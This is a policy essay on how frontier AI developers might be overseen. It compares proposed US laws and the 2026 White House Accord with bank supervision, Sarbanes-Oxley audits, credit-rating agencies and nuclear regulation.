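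Under the draft, the evaluators inside each company would test models against standards set by the government. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. Hashim and colleagues consider the draft the strongest of the three main bills.

The draft would also let CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office, require a developer to set and keep limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow, and to maintain a certain amount of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that together these powers could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

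In February 2018, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017, about $1.95 trillion in assets, because its staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The Federal Reserve lifted the cap in June 2025, once it was satisfied that the bank had improved its management and controls. Wells Fargo lost a lot of business under the cap, so executives had a strong reason to fix the problems. An AI supervisor could use the same method, for example by barring a developer from training a more capable model until it had fixed its security. But CAISI would first have to decide how to measure capability, whereas the Federal Reserve could read Wells Fargo's size off a balance sheet.

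The evaluators' work of testing models would be closer to aircraft certification than to bank supervision, even if they worked on site. To supervise the company, officials would also need to read its internal messages, follow its plans and ask why managers had overruled a safety team. The final bill should explicitly give them those powers.

The 18-month delay before most of the measures take effect is a more immediate weakness, because the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers almost at once. If Congress passed the bill in July 2027, the delayed measures would start in January 2029. Until then, the government could stop a model but would have no staff inside companies to tell it when to. Congress could avoid this by placing a small team in the companies immediately, with a right to information and no other powers, while CAISI wrote the standards.

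### How much danger to accept

Bank supervisors can measure risk, though imperfectly. If a bank's capital ratio drops from 10% to 6%, everyone agrees that the bank has become less safe, but there is no such ratio for an AI model.

Supporters of supervision can reply that judgement is most useful when danger is hard to measure. An examiner can notice that a developer has cut its safety team in half, or that engineers no longer read the alerts from a monitoring system, without having to quantify the danger. This is a good reason to start supervision before anyone knows how to write precise rules.

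It also leaves supervisors with a decision that officials may not be entitled to make. Tarullo explains that in the 1960s, when banks had few binding rules, examiners in effect decided how many bank failures the country should accept in return for more lending. Today's capital rules contain that decision, and a supervisor's main job is to stop banks from undermining it. An AI supervisor would be in the same position as the 1960s examiners. Two teams could look at the same evidence and reach opposite conclusions because one thought a model's benefits justified a small chance of a serious cyberattack and the other did not.

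Congress could reduce this problem by writing a few firm requirements into the law. It might bar developers from releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, or from running one internally without a tested way to shut it down. Supervisors would still have to judge whether a developer had met these requirements, but Congress would already have decided that the requirements were worth having.

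### Remedies for capture

Supervisors who spend years with one company can come to see things its way, and they may also hope to work there. Both risks would be worse in AI, where companies pay far more than the government and many people qualified to supervise a developer have friends who work for one.

Banking agencies use several remedies. They move examiners to a different bank, typically after about five years. A 2004 law bars a senior examiner from taking a job with a bank for a year after supervising it. Agencies also compare several banks in one examination, have colleagues review a team's conclusions, and sometimes ask one person to argue against the majority.

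Evidence that these remedies work is patchy, and the best of it concerns having more than one supervisor. Federal and state agencies take turns examining many state-chartered banks on a fixed schedule, so researchers can compare how the two treat the same bank. Sumit Agarwal and three other economists found in 2014 that federal examiners lowered ratings about twice as often as state examiners did. A second agency with different loyalties can evidently catch problems that the first one tolerates. For AI, a state regulator could be that second agency if Congress left state laws in place, as the SAFE AI Act would.

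There is much less direct evidence about rotating individual examiners, and the drawback is that each new examiner has to learn the company from the beginning. But AI models change every few months, so five years is a very long posting, and two might be better.

Another common suggestion, keeping examiners out of the bank's offices so that they do not become too friendly with its staff, could do harm. In 1983 a federal office that supervised savings institutions moved from Arkansas to Texas, and most of its examiners left. John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche found that the institutions it covered then took much more risk than similar ones elsewhere. AI supervisors could do much of their reading remotely, but they should probably inspect model weights on the developer's premises. Wills warns that supervisors with access to company secrets would become a target for hackers, and a second copy of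 the weights in a government building would give thieves another place to steal them from.

Politicians could also capture supervisors. Tarullo expects supervision to become less reliable if presidents gain more control over the banking agencies. CAISI's evaluators would answer to the president from the start. An official who wanted to punish a developer could use a team inside the company to look for an excuse. Requiring written reasons, allowing a quick appeal to a court and reporting regularly to Congress would make that harder.

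### Finding the examiners

A good bank examiner needs to understand complicated transactions and be willing to have an unpleasant conversation with an executive. An AI examiner would need the same confidence and up-to-date research skills. Governments are often unwilling to match private salaries, so Wills hopes to attract such people with public service and the chance to make important decisions. Some would come for those reasons, but it is less clear that they would stay, and losing one expert from a team of 20 would matter a great deal.

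Tarullo thinks AI may eventually be the best way to improve bank supervision, because software could search far more of a bank's records than examiners can. Someone supervising AI companies would be tempted to use AI too, but should be more careful with it, given how unreliable METR's AI agents were in the OpenAI investigation. The supervisor would also have to avoid depending on a model made by the company under examination.

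### Too big to fail, and small enough to escape

Governments rescue large banks because their failure hurts other people. In 2008 and 2009 the US Treasury put more than $200 billion of capital into hundreds of banks. In 2023 the government protected even the uninsured depositors of Silicon Valley Bank. First Republic, a bank with fewer weaknesses, still failed weeks later because its customers had panicked. Rescues harm competition as well as costing taxpayers money. If lenders expect the government to save a big bank, they will lend to it at lower interest rates than to a small one, and it can take more risks.

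AI developers do not hold people's savings, so they would not face a bank run, but they owe large sums to data-centre builders and other suppliers, which have their own lenders. In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that a government guarantee could help pay for data centres, but soon withdrew the suggestion. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, responded that there would be no federal bailout, because other developers would take a failed company's place.

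Sacks was probably right about the models, since customers can move to a rival, though the Pentagon took months to do so. A developer whose model is too important to switch off is a closer counterpart to a bank that is "too big to fail". A supervisor would hesitate to suspend that model as much as an industry body would, much like the OCC once hesitated to close a bank over a modest breach. Resolution plans would help, because a supervisor could require the developer to keep an older, safer model ready and to practise switching customers to it.

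Smaller firms need lighter rules, since a start-up could not cope with 20 resident officials. Bank rules already vary by size. A 2018 law raised the main threshold for the strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, although the Federal Reserve could still apply some of them to banks above $100 billion. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had asked Congress for a higher threshold in 2015. The lighter tier let SVB leave its bond losses out of its capital, and the bank would not have faced a Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. Thresholds can also discourage growth. New York Community Bancorp kept its assets just under $50 billion for years to avoid stricter rules.

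The bills on frontier AI may create tiers too. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, which describes the forerunner of the FRONTIER Act, lists separate definitions for a "frontier developer" and a "large frontier developer". Size is a reasonable guide to risk in banking, because a bigger bank usually does more damage when it fails, but it is a poorer guide in AI, where a small company could also produce a dangerous model. A fairer system would require little more of small developers than a short regular report and prompt notice of serious incidents, but would let the supervisor assign a full team within days if one of their models proved dangerous. The supervisor would need to move that quickly because an AI developer could outgrow its supervision, as SVB did, and could do so in a single training run.

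## Company audits and credit ratings: outside checkers paid by the firm

Two weeks before regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank, the accounting firm KPMG approved the bank's annual accounts. American companies that sell shares to the public must hire and pay an outside auditor to check their accounts. In September 2026, six AI companies agreed to hire outside auditors to check their safety controls. Company auditing is therefore the closest precedent for what US developers have accepted. Its main weakness is that an auditor should serve the public but depends on the company for its fee.

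### How Enron's auditor failed

The energy trader Enron kept large debts out of its accounts by placing them in partnerships. Accounting rules allowed this if outsiders controlled a partnership and had put up at least 3% of its capital. Some of Enron's partnerships did not meet these conditions. Enron's finance chief, Andrew Fastow, ran others and made more than $30 million from them. In November 2001 Enron corrected its accounts, which cut its reported past profits by almost $600 million, and on 2 December it filed for bankruptcy.

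Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest accounting firms, had approved Enron's accounts every year. In 2000 Enron paid it $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work. In February 2001 senior partners at Andersen discussed dropping Enron because its accounting was so risky. They kept it as a client, and one noted that fees could reach $100 million a year. The next month, after Enron complained, Andersen took Carl Bass off the account. Bass was an in-house expert who had objected to Enron's methods.

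Enron's board also had an audit committee, led by a former dean of Stanford's business school. The board still set aside its ethics code so that Fastow could run partnerships that traded with Enron. Enron was also paying one committee member $72,000 a year as a consultant. Accounting firms were meant to check one another as well. Deloitte reviewed Andersen in 2001 and gave it a clean report, which Andersen publicised a month after Enron's bankruptcy.

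Andersen's staff had shredded Enron documents as regulators began asking questions. A jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that summer. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, long after most of Andersen's 85,000 employees had left.

That June another Andersen client, the telephone company WorldCom, admitted that it had recorded $3.8 billion of running costs as investments. Its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, had found the fraud and taken it to the board's audit committee. Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the following month, with only three votes against.

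### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act bars auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, such as designing their accounting systems. The partner in charge of an audit must hand over to someone else after five years. Independent directors on the audit committee now hire, pay and oversee the auditor, a job that managers often used to do. Those directors cannot take consulting fees from the company.

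The chief executive and finance chief must certify that each annual and quarterly report is accurate. An executive who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years. But convictions are hard to get. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, the first chief executive to stand trial under this rule, was acquitted in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty.

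Managers must also assess the company's internal controls every year, and at larger companies the auditor must give its own opinion of them. An internal control is a routine that prevents or catches mistakes. Suppose a company requires two managers to approve every payment above $1 million. The auditor checks a random sample of 60 such payments for both approvals. If 5% of these payments lacked an approval, the chance that the sample included none of them would be 0.95^60, or just under 5%. A clean sample is therefore fairly good evidence that managers follow the rule, but it does not show that two approvals are enough to stop a fraud.

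The tests cost small companies proportionally more. In 2006 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that among companies that had complied, those worth more than $1 billion paid a median of 13 cents in audit fees for every $100 of revenue, while those worth $75 million or less paid $1.14. The economist Peter Iliev compared companies just above and below the $75 million threshold and found that the tests led companies to report profits more cautiously but lowered the market value of small companies. In 2010 Congress permanently exempted the smallest companies from the auditor's opinion on controls, and in 2012 it exempted many newly listed companies for up to five years. The GAO reported in 2025 that audit fees rose by a median of $219,000, or 13%, in the year a company lost its exemption.

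Cost is a weaker objection for frontier developers, the largest of which earn billions of dollars a year.

### Who inspects the auditors

The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit body under the SEC. It sets auditing standards and can fine auditors or bar them from auditing public companies. It inspects accounting firms with more than 100 public-company clients every year and most others at least once every three years. Most of its money comes from a compulsory fee on public companies, so it does not depend on the goodwill of the accounting firms it inspects.

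Inspectors choose some of a firm's audits and check whether it gathered enough evidence for its opinion. In the 2024 inspections, 39% of the audits fell short, down from 46% a year earlier. At the four largest firms, 20% fell short. A deficient audit does not mean the accounts were wrong. Inspectors also pick many of the riskier audits, so the rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the deficient audits had serious gaps even though the firms knew inspectors might check their work.

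Evidence suggests that inspection improves audits. Phillip Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors that the board could inspect with those whose governments kept its inspectors out. The auditors open to inspection were more likely to report weak controls and to warn that a client might fail. In 2020 Congress threatened to remove companies from US exchanges if inspectors could not see their audits, and in 2022 China let the inspectors in. They found serious deficiencies in seven of the first eight audits they reviewed.

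Auditors can cheat on inspections as well. KPMG hired staff from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors, and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors would examine. It then improved the paperwork for some of those audits before the inspections. The SEC fined KPMG $50 million in 2019.

After Andersen's collapse, only four large firms remained: Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC. According to the GAO, in 2006 they audited 98% of the roughly 1,500 American public companies with revenue above $1 billion. Having so few firms makes it difficult to punish any of them severely. In 2005 KPMG admitted selling fraudulent tax shelters and paid $456 million, but prosecutors did not take it to trial, partly because they feared destroying another firm.

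### Credit ratings, the failed version

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. Investors originally paid for these ratings, but around 1970 the agencies began charging the borrowers who issued the bonds, an arrangement known as issuer-pays. From 1975 the SEC's rules used ratings from a few agencies it recognised, and many institutions could buy only bonds that those agencies rated highly. Borrowers therefore needed a good rating even if no one valued the analysis behind it.

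Having borrowers pay for their own ratings worked tolerably well for ordinary company bonds, because thousands of borrowers each paid a small part of an agency's income. To create mortgage securities, a bank would combine thousands of home loans and divide the income into slices, with the lower slices absorbing the first losses. But a relatively small group of banks arranged most of these deals, and they could take their business to another agency.

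Suppose a bank wants to sell bonds backed by a $1 billion pool of mortgages. One rating agency requires the lower-rated bonds to absorb losses of up to 20% of the pool, so the bank can sell $800 million of bonds rated AAA, the top rating. Another agency requires only 15%, so the bank can sell $850 million. If AAA bonds pay investors two percentage points less in interest than the lower-rated bonds, the more lenient agency saves the bank $1 million a year on the extra $50 million. The bank hires that agency, and the stricter one loses most or all of its fee.

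The official inquiry into the 2008 crisis found that Moody's earned $887 million from rating such products in 2006, 44% of its revenue. That year it gave the top rating to about 30 mortgage securities every working day, and it later downgraded 83% of them. An analyst at its rival S&P wrote in 2007 that a deal "could be structured by cows and we would rate it". For most of this period, the agencies had no equivalent of the audit inspectors, because the SEC gained clear power to examine them only in 2007.

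Frontier AI looks more like mortgage securities than company bonds in that its auditors would have few potential clients. An auditor with six clients paying equal fees would lose a sixth of its income if it annoyed one into leaving, and would have few others to replace it with.

Audits can become more accurate when the firm being checked no longer chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists, including Esther Duflo and Michael Greenstone, ran an experiment with pollution auditors, whom factories normally chose and paid. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the researchers made these changes together, the experiment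 doesn't show which mattered most. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to rate mortgage securities, but the final law only ordered a study, and issuers still choose and pay the agencies.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's name for AI. The text takes up one page. It commits each company to four "layers" of control, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) sets out in detail:

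1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
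4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. Mascellino (2026) adds in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements.

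The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when officials met the signatories. By 31 December, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce how it will introduce the controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027. The companies say only that they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by the same date, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

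Companies will hire auditors in December, a month before the standards are due. These auditors may end up helping to write the controls they will later judge, a conflict of interest that Congress tried to remove from accounting in 2002.

### The accord beside Sarbanes-Oxley

| | Sarbanes-Oxley and its rules | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Managers assess them every year | Companies set up and monitor them |
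| Internal team | Not in the Act, though the New York Stock Exchange requires one | Required |
| Executives' signatures | On every annual and quarterly report | On the accord only |
| Board committee | Independent directors hire and pay the auditor | Independent directors receive its reports |
| Who may audit | Registered firms that do little consulting for the client | Any "independent" auditor or evaluator |
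| Standard | Public accounting and auditing rules | Whether controls work "as intended" |
| Inspection of auditors | By a public board | None |
| Publication | Auditor's opinion in the annual report | None required |
| Penalties | Fines, prison, loss of registration | None |

The accord is stronger on one point, the internal team, and the WorldCom case showed how useful such a team can be. It is weakest on the standard, because a safety auditor would have only the developer's own intentions to check against, whereas a financial auditor can point to a public rulebook when a manager disagrees. If a developer intends its staff to read a sample of safety alerts once a month, an auditor can confirm that they do and pass the control, but someone still has to decide whether once a month is enough.

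Rules about who may audit would also matter immediately, because the large accounting firms already do business with AI developers. PwC became OpenAI's first reseller in 2024, and Deloitte announced in 2025 that it would make Anthropic's Claude available to 470,000 staff. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that critics have attacked some specialist evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Many other experts work for the developers, a problem also raised in NTIA's *Ecosystem Requirements*, a US government report. Strict rules on independence could therefore leave too few evaluators at first.

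Nobody would inspect the AI auditors. Stanford HAI's *Radical Proposal* describes a remedy that the researcher Deborah Raji presented in 2021. An oversight board would certify AI auditors, set their standards and oversee their work, while a regulator would arrange their access to company data. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has some of the necessary expertise, but its staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), which has raised concerns about its independence. Congress would have to protect any oversight board's funding and appointments. Even the accounting board is vulnerable, as the House voted in 2025 to abolish it and give its work to the SEC, though the provision did not pass the Senate.

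Without a public report, outsiders cannot tell a thorough audit from a superficial one. Raji and three colleagues warned in *Outsider Oversight* that companies could ignore an audit's results, and that in the AI hiring industry even well-executed audits risked being co-opted. Some parts of a safety report, such as instructions for getting past a safeguard, would have to stay secret, but the audit's scope, the auditor's fee and the overall conclusion could be made public.

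Companies could still face some penalties. Securities law punishes those that mislead investors about something important, which could include a safety audit that never took place. Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company already sell shares to the public, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic has prepared a prospectus to do so. The Federal Trade Commission can also act against deceptive promises to consumers, although its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force that negotiated the accord's deadlines. Both routes punish false statements about safety but don't require a company to be safe.

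### Two auditors object

Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so stricter rules on auditors could bring it business. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, welcomes the accord but objects that it does not specify who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. An evaluator might have helped design the controls, or might agree to leave the biggest risks out of the assessment. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties and independent review of the auditors' work. She also thinks the job needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to test a company's controls.

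Patrick Sullivan is a vice president at A-LIGN, which sells cybersecurity compliance audits (A-LIGN staff profile, *Patrick Sullivan*). In the commentary *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), Sullivan argues that a credible market protects careful auditors from competitors who undercut them. Financial auditing has had such competitors even with inspections. In 2024 the SEC shut down BF Borgers, a small firm with many clients, after finding that it had faked compliance with auditing standards in work that affected more than 1,500 filings.

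Both firms would gain if the government required qualifications they already had, and a non-profit evaluator with better technical skills might not qualify. That is a reason to let someone other than the existing audit firms write the rules, but it does not weaken the objection, which the experience of the rating agencies supports.

### Voluntary first, law later

Supporters reply that the accord is only the beginning. Its text says that it may eventually make sense to turn the four layers into laws or regulations. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both called the accord "a start". Writing for the Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though questions remain unanswered. Companies and auditors could use a voluntary period to learn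 which controls are worth testing before Congress writes them into law.

Financial auditing was common practice before the law required it. By 1926, more than four fifths of the companies on the New York Stock Exchange had outside auditors. Congress made audits compulsory in the 1930s, after the crash of 1929, and passed Sarbanes-Oxley only after the Enron and WorldCom scandals. These disasters created the political support for laws that voluntary practice had made easier to write.

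AI companies have made this kind of promise before. In July 2023 seven of them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, gave President Biden voluntary commitments that called for third-party oversight but did not specify who would do the auditing, Fortune (2023) reported. The White House presented them as "an important first step" towards laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Tech Companies Can Make Recent AI Commitments Count* (2023). More than three years later Congress has not passed any such laws, and the 2026 accord does not specify who will do the auditing either. Trump still opposes federal legislation, Duball reports, and his adviser David Sacks has treated the accord as the companies "accepting responsibility".

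In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, Germer (2026) calls the FRONTIER Act, with its compulsory audits, a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight begins too late unless companies keep records as events happen and someone truly independent verifies them. After Andersen shredded documents, Congress made it a crime to destroy audit papers, and auditors must now keep them for seven years. Developers could start by keeping the logs of their training runs, safety tests and monitoring alerts for at least as long. Without these records, auditors working under a future law will be unable to check what happened in 2026.

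## Nuclear power and the international atomic agency: catastrophic risk at home and between states

Congress required a licence for every private nuclear reactor from the start, because one bad accident could contaminate a whole region, whereas it tightened company audits only after Enron and WorldCom collapsed. Because countries can also use nuclear technology to make bombs, governments set up the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1957 to spread the technology's peaceful uses and check that nobody diverted material to weapons. Sam Altman of OpenAI has called for a similar agency for AI, and others want a national AI commission partly modelled on the US nuclear regulator.

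### One agency with two jobs

The 1946 Act had kept reactors under government ownership. In 1954 Congress let companies build and own them under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had to promote the new industry as well as regulate it. The commission helped pay for research on early commercial reactors and lent fuel for some of them free of charge, and its staff then judged whether the same reactors were safe.

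The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies asked to build an experimental reactor about 30 miles from Detroit. The commission's own safety advisers reported that nobody yet had enough evidence that it could run there without endangering the public. The commission withheld the report and issued a construction permit anyway. In 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant in the reactor and some of the fuel melted, though this harmed no one outside.

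By the early 1970s the commission had lost much of its credibility. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission's approach made "a mockery" of environmental law. At hearings the next year, some of the commission's own experts doubted that emergency cooling systems would work as it claimed. Congress abolished the commission in 1974. A new energy agency, now part of the Department of Energy, took over research and promotion, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and inspection.

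Regulating nuclear power and promoting it are hard to keep separate permanently. In 2024 Congress told the NRC to rewrite its mission so that regulation would not "unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear power, and in 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months. AI regulation could begin with the same conflict of interest, because all three main bills would put the regulator in the Commerce Department, which also runs a programme to promote exports of American AI.

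### Licences and resident inspectors

For decades a company needed a permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it, so it could spend billions on a plant and never use it. The Shoreham plant on Long Island cost about $6 billion but never sold electricity commercially, because the state and county refused to help plan an evacuation. In 1989 the NRC introduced a combined licence, under which it settles the main safety questions before construction and later checks that the company built what it promised.

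A developer that spent $5 billion training a model and then failed a release test would be in Shoreham's position. The regulator could reduce that risk by agreeing on the tests and pass marks before training, but could not remove it, because nobody knows exactly what a model will be able to do until it has been trained.

Since the late 1970s the NRC has also based inspectors at nuclear plants, normally at least two at each. They can enter almost any part of the plant without warning, watch repairs and sit in on meetings. They move to another site after at most seven years. Bank supervisors work in much the same way, but resident nuclear inspectors can also look at the equipment.

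Inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio missed one of the most serious faults in the nuclear industry's history. In 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the plant to check its reactor lid for cracks by the end of the year. The owner asked to wait for a planned shutdown, and the NRC let the plant run until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving a lining less than half an inch thick to hold in the pressure. The resident inspectors had known about acid deposits but had not recognised what they meant. The NRC's inspector general concluded that concern about the owner's costs had influenced the decision to wait.

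### Insurance with a ceiling

In the 1950s private insurers would not cover the full cost of a reactor accident, and companies would not build reactors without that coverage. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped what victims could claim from the industry. At first the government was to pay most of the money below the cap, but from 1975 Congress shifted that cost to reactor owners as a group.

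| | 1957 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| First payment | $60 million from a pool of private insurers | $500 million from a pool of private insurers |
| Second payment | Up to $500 million from the government | Up to about $166 million per reactor from all owners |
| Ceiling | $560 million | About $16 billion |

A government study in 1957 estimated the worst possible property damage at $7 billion, so the first liability cap covered 8% of it. Compensation for the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan has cost several times today's American cap. For damage above the cap, victims depend on Congress to vote them more money.

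The best feature of the current system is that every owner helps pay for an accident at any plant. Six AI developers could fund a $16 billion pool by promising about $2.7 billion each, which would give them a reason to worry about the most careless developer among them. But a cap on liability also weakens a developer's incentive to prevent damage far above the cap, so a pool would have to accompany safety rules.

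### Hostages of each other

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Operators misread their instruments and cut the emergency water supply, and about half the reactor core melted. The plant released little radiation. The same sequence had begun at the Davis-Besse plant eighteen months earlier, but operators caught it in time. An engineer at the manufacturer of both reactors had urged managers to warn other plants, but no warning went out.

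The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations that December, and every company with a nuclear plant joined. About every two years, a team that includes staff from other plants spends roughly two weeks observing each plant. The institute grades the plant from 1 to 5 and shares the grades with the companies' chief executives at a private annual meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premium.

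The political scientist Joseph Rees called the companies "hostages of each other", because another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. But peer pressure alone did not always work. The institute criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant after finding that operators were sleeping on duty. The institute then sent a scathing assessment to the owner's directors, and the chief executive soon left.

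A typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and less than one a year by the 2000s. The institute probably contributed to the decline, but so did NRC rules and changes of ownership. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in 2012 that deregulation and consolidation improved reactors' operating performance by about 10%.

AI developers have the same reason to form such an institute, since a catastrophe caused by one developer's model would probably bring restrictions on all developers. However, electricity companies in 1979 mostly had local monopolies, so they lost nothing by helping one another. An AI developer may gain customers when a rival has a smaller accident, and reviewers from a competitor could learn valuable secrets. Full-time reviewers with no ties to a developer would be safer than visiting engineers. They would also need a regulator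 like the NRC to act when a company ignored them.

### Did the regulator stop new plants?

American utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, and then ordered none for about thirty years. Critics of the NRC blame its rules, and some evidence supports them. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff calculated in 1981 that the real cost of new reactors had risen by 142% between 1971 and 1978, compared with 68% for coal plants. He attributed much of the rise to safety standards, which regulators tightened partly because more reactors meant more chances of an accident.

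Later studies found other causes. A 2020 study of five decades of US data by Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that over half of the cost increase between 1976 and 1987 came from "soft" costs such as supervising workers. The cost of the building that contains the reactor more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, and safety rules explained only part of that. At recent plants, workers were as little as one thirteenth as productive as the industry had expected.

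In 2016, Jessica Lovering, Arthur Yip and Ted Nordhaus compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the US, especially for plants still under construction at the time of Three Mile Island, but fell in South Korea, which repeatedly built similar reactors. South Korea is an imperfect model because suppliers faked safety certificates for thousands of parts, as investigators discovered in 2012. Still, its falling costs suggest that safety regulation doesn't inevitably make reactors more expensive.

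Demand for electricity also grew more slowly after 1973, and high interest rates made delays very expensive. If a utility had borrowed $2 billion at 12%, each extra year of construction cost at least $240 million in interest, whether the delay came from a new rule or a badly managed site.

The recent case of NuScale, which designs small reactors, supports the same conclusion. The company spent more than $500 million getting a design approved, which few start-ups could afford. The NRC certified the design in January 2023, but that November NuScale and its customers cancelled the first plant because the electricity would have cost too much.

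Regulation was therefore one substantial cause among several, and changing the rules during construction was especially harmful. A regulator that is held responsible only for reactor accidents has no reason to count deaths caused by pollution from coal plants built instead. An AI regulator could make the same mistake if it ignored the benefits of the models it delayed.

### Proposals for a national commission

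In an online post on 10 September, Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, called for a federal agency "like we have for nuclear power and airplanes" (Khanna, 2026). Later that month he announced plans for a Human Control Over AI Act, which Stan (2026) describes in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. The agency would license the training and deployment of frontier models and regulate AI chips. Independent auditors inside every developer would report directly to it. Companies would need extensive liability insurance before releasing a model, and employees who disabled safeguards would face criminal penalties.

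The bill would ban self-improving models until federal safeguards existed and the agency approved the work. This goes further than nuclear law in 1954, when Congress licensed an industry it wanted to grow. Khanna consulted safety groups, including METR, rather than starting from AI executives' requests. That reduces the risk of regulatory capture during drafting, though developers would still employ most of the experts whom the auditors would need to understand.

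In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, the law professor Cass Sunstein (2026) is more tentative. He would give a commission of perhaps five members the power to investigate, demand reports, write rules and impose fines. It could issue emergency orders against imminent or catastrophic threats, probably subject to court review. Its rules would generally have to take account of both costs and benefits, which would guard against counting only accidents. Sunstein is undecided about licensing and making AI companies pay for the commission. The NRC issues licenses and recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates.

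Sunstein would like the commission to be independent of the president, as Congress intended the NRC to be, but doubts that the Constitution still allows it after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Supreme Court's six-to-three ruling overturned a 1935 precedent that had protected the heads of such agencies from dismissal without cause. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that a president needs "officers he can trust" (Clark, Cheuk and Farah, 2026, *Supreme Court hands Trump new power over independent agencies*). In dissent, Justice Sonia Sotomayor named the NRC among the agencies likely to lose their independence. A year earlier, Trump had dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause.

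Sunstein suggests that a president could publicly promise not to dismiss AI commissioners without good cause. No court could enforce the promise, but breaking it would attract attention. Congress could also require the commission to publish its inspectors' findings, with dangerous details removed. A president could still replace commissioners who wanted to stop a dangerous model, but the public would already have read their reasons.

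### The Baruch Plan

A national regulator cannot control what other countries do. In 1946 the US proposed that an international authority, rather than individual countries, control the dangerous parts of nuclear technology. A State Department committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspection alone would fail if countries could legally run their own uranium mines and enrichment plants, because inspectors would have to prove what each country intended to do with the product. If only the international authority could run them, the existence of any national plant would be proof of a violation.

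The financier Bernard Baruch presented the plan to the United Nations (UN) that June, adding that no country should be able to veto punishment for violations. The US would give up its bombs only after the control system was working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first and insisted on keeping its veto. It was also building its own bomb, and the US tested two more bombs in the Pacific during the negotiations. The UN's atomic commission approved the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further.

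Countries would find it just as hard to agree on the order of the steps for AI. The leading country would have little reason to give up its advantage before it could check on others, and those behind it would be reluctant to accept checks that kept them there. Forethought's proposal for an international AGI project based on Intelsat faces the same problem, because it would require members to ban frontier training outside the project.

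### What atomic inspectors count

President Dwight Eisenhower offered a more modest bargain in 1953. Countries would get help with peaceful nuclear technology if they accepted checks on its use, known as safeguards. The IAEA opened in Vienna four years later. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. The US, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China could keep their weapons, but all parties agreed to negotiate towards disarmament.

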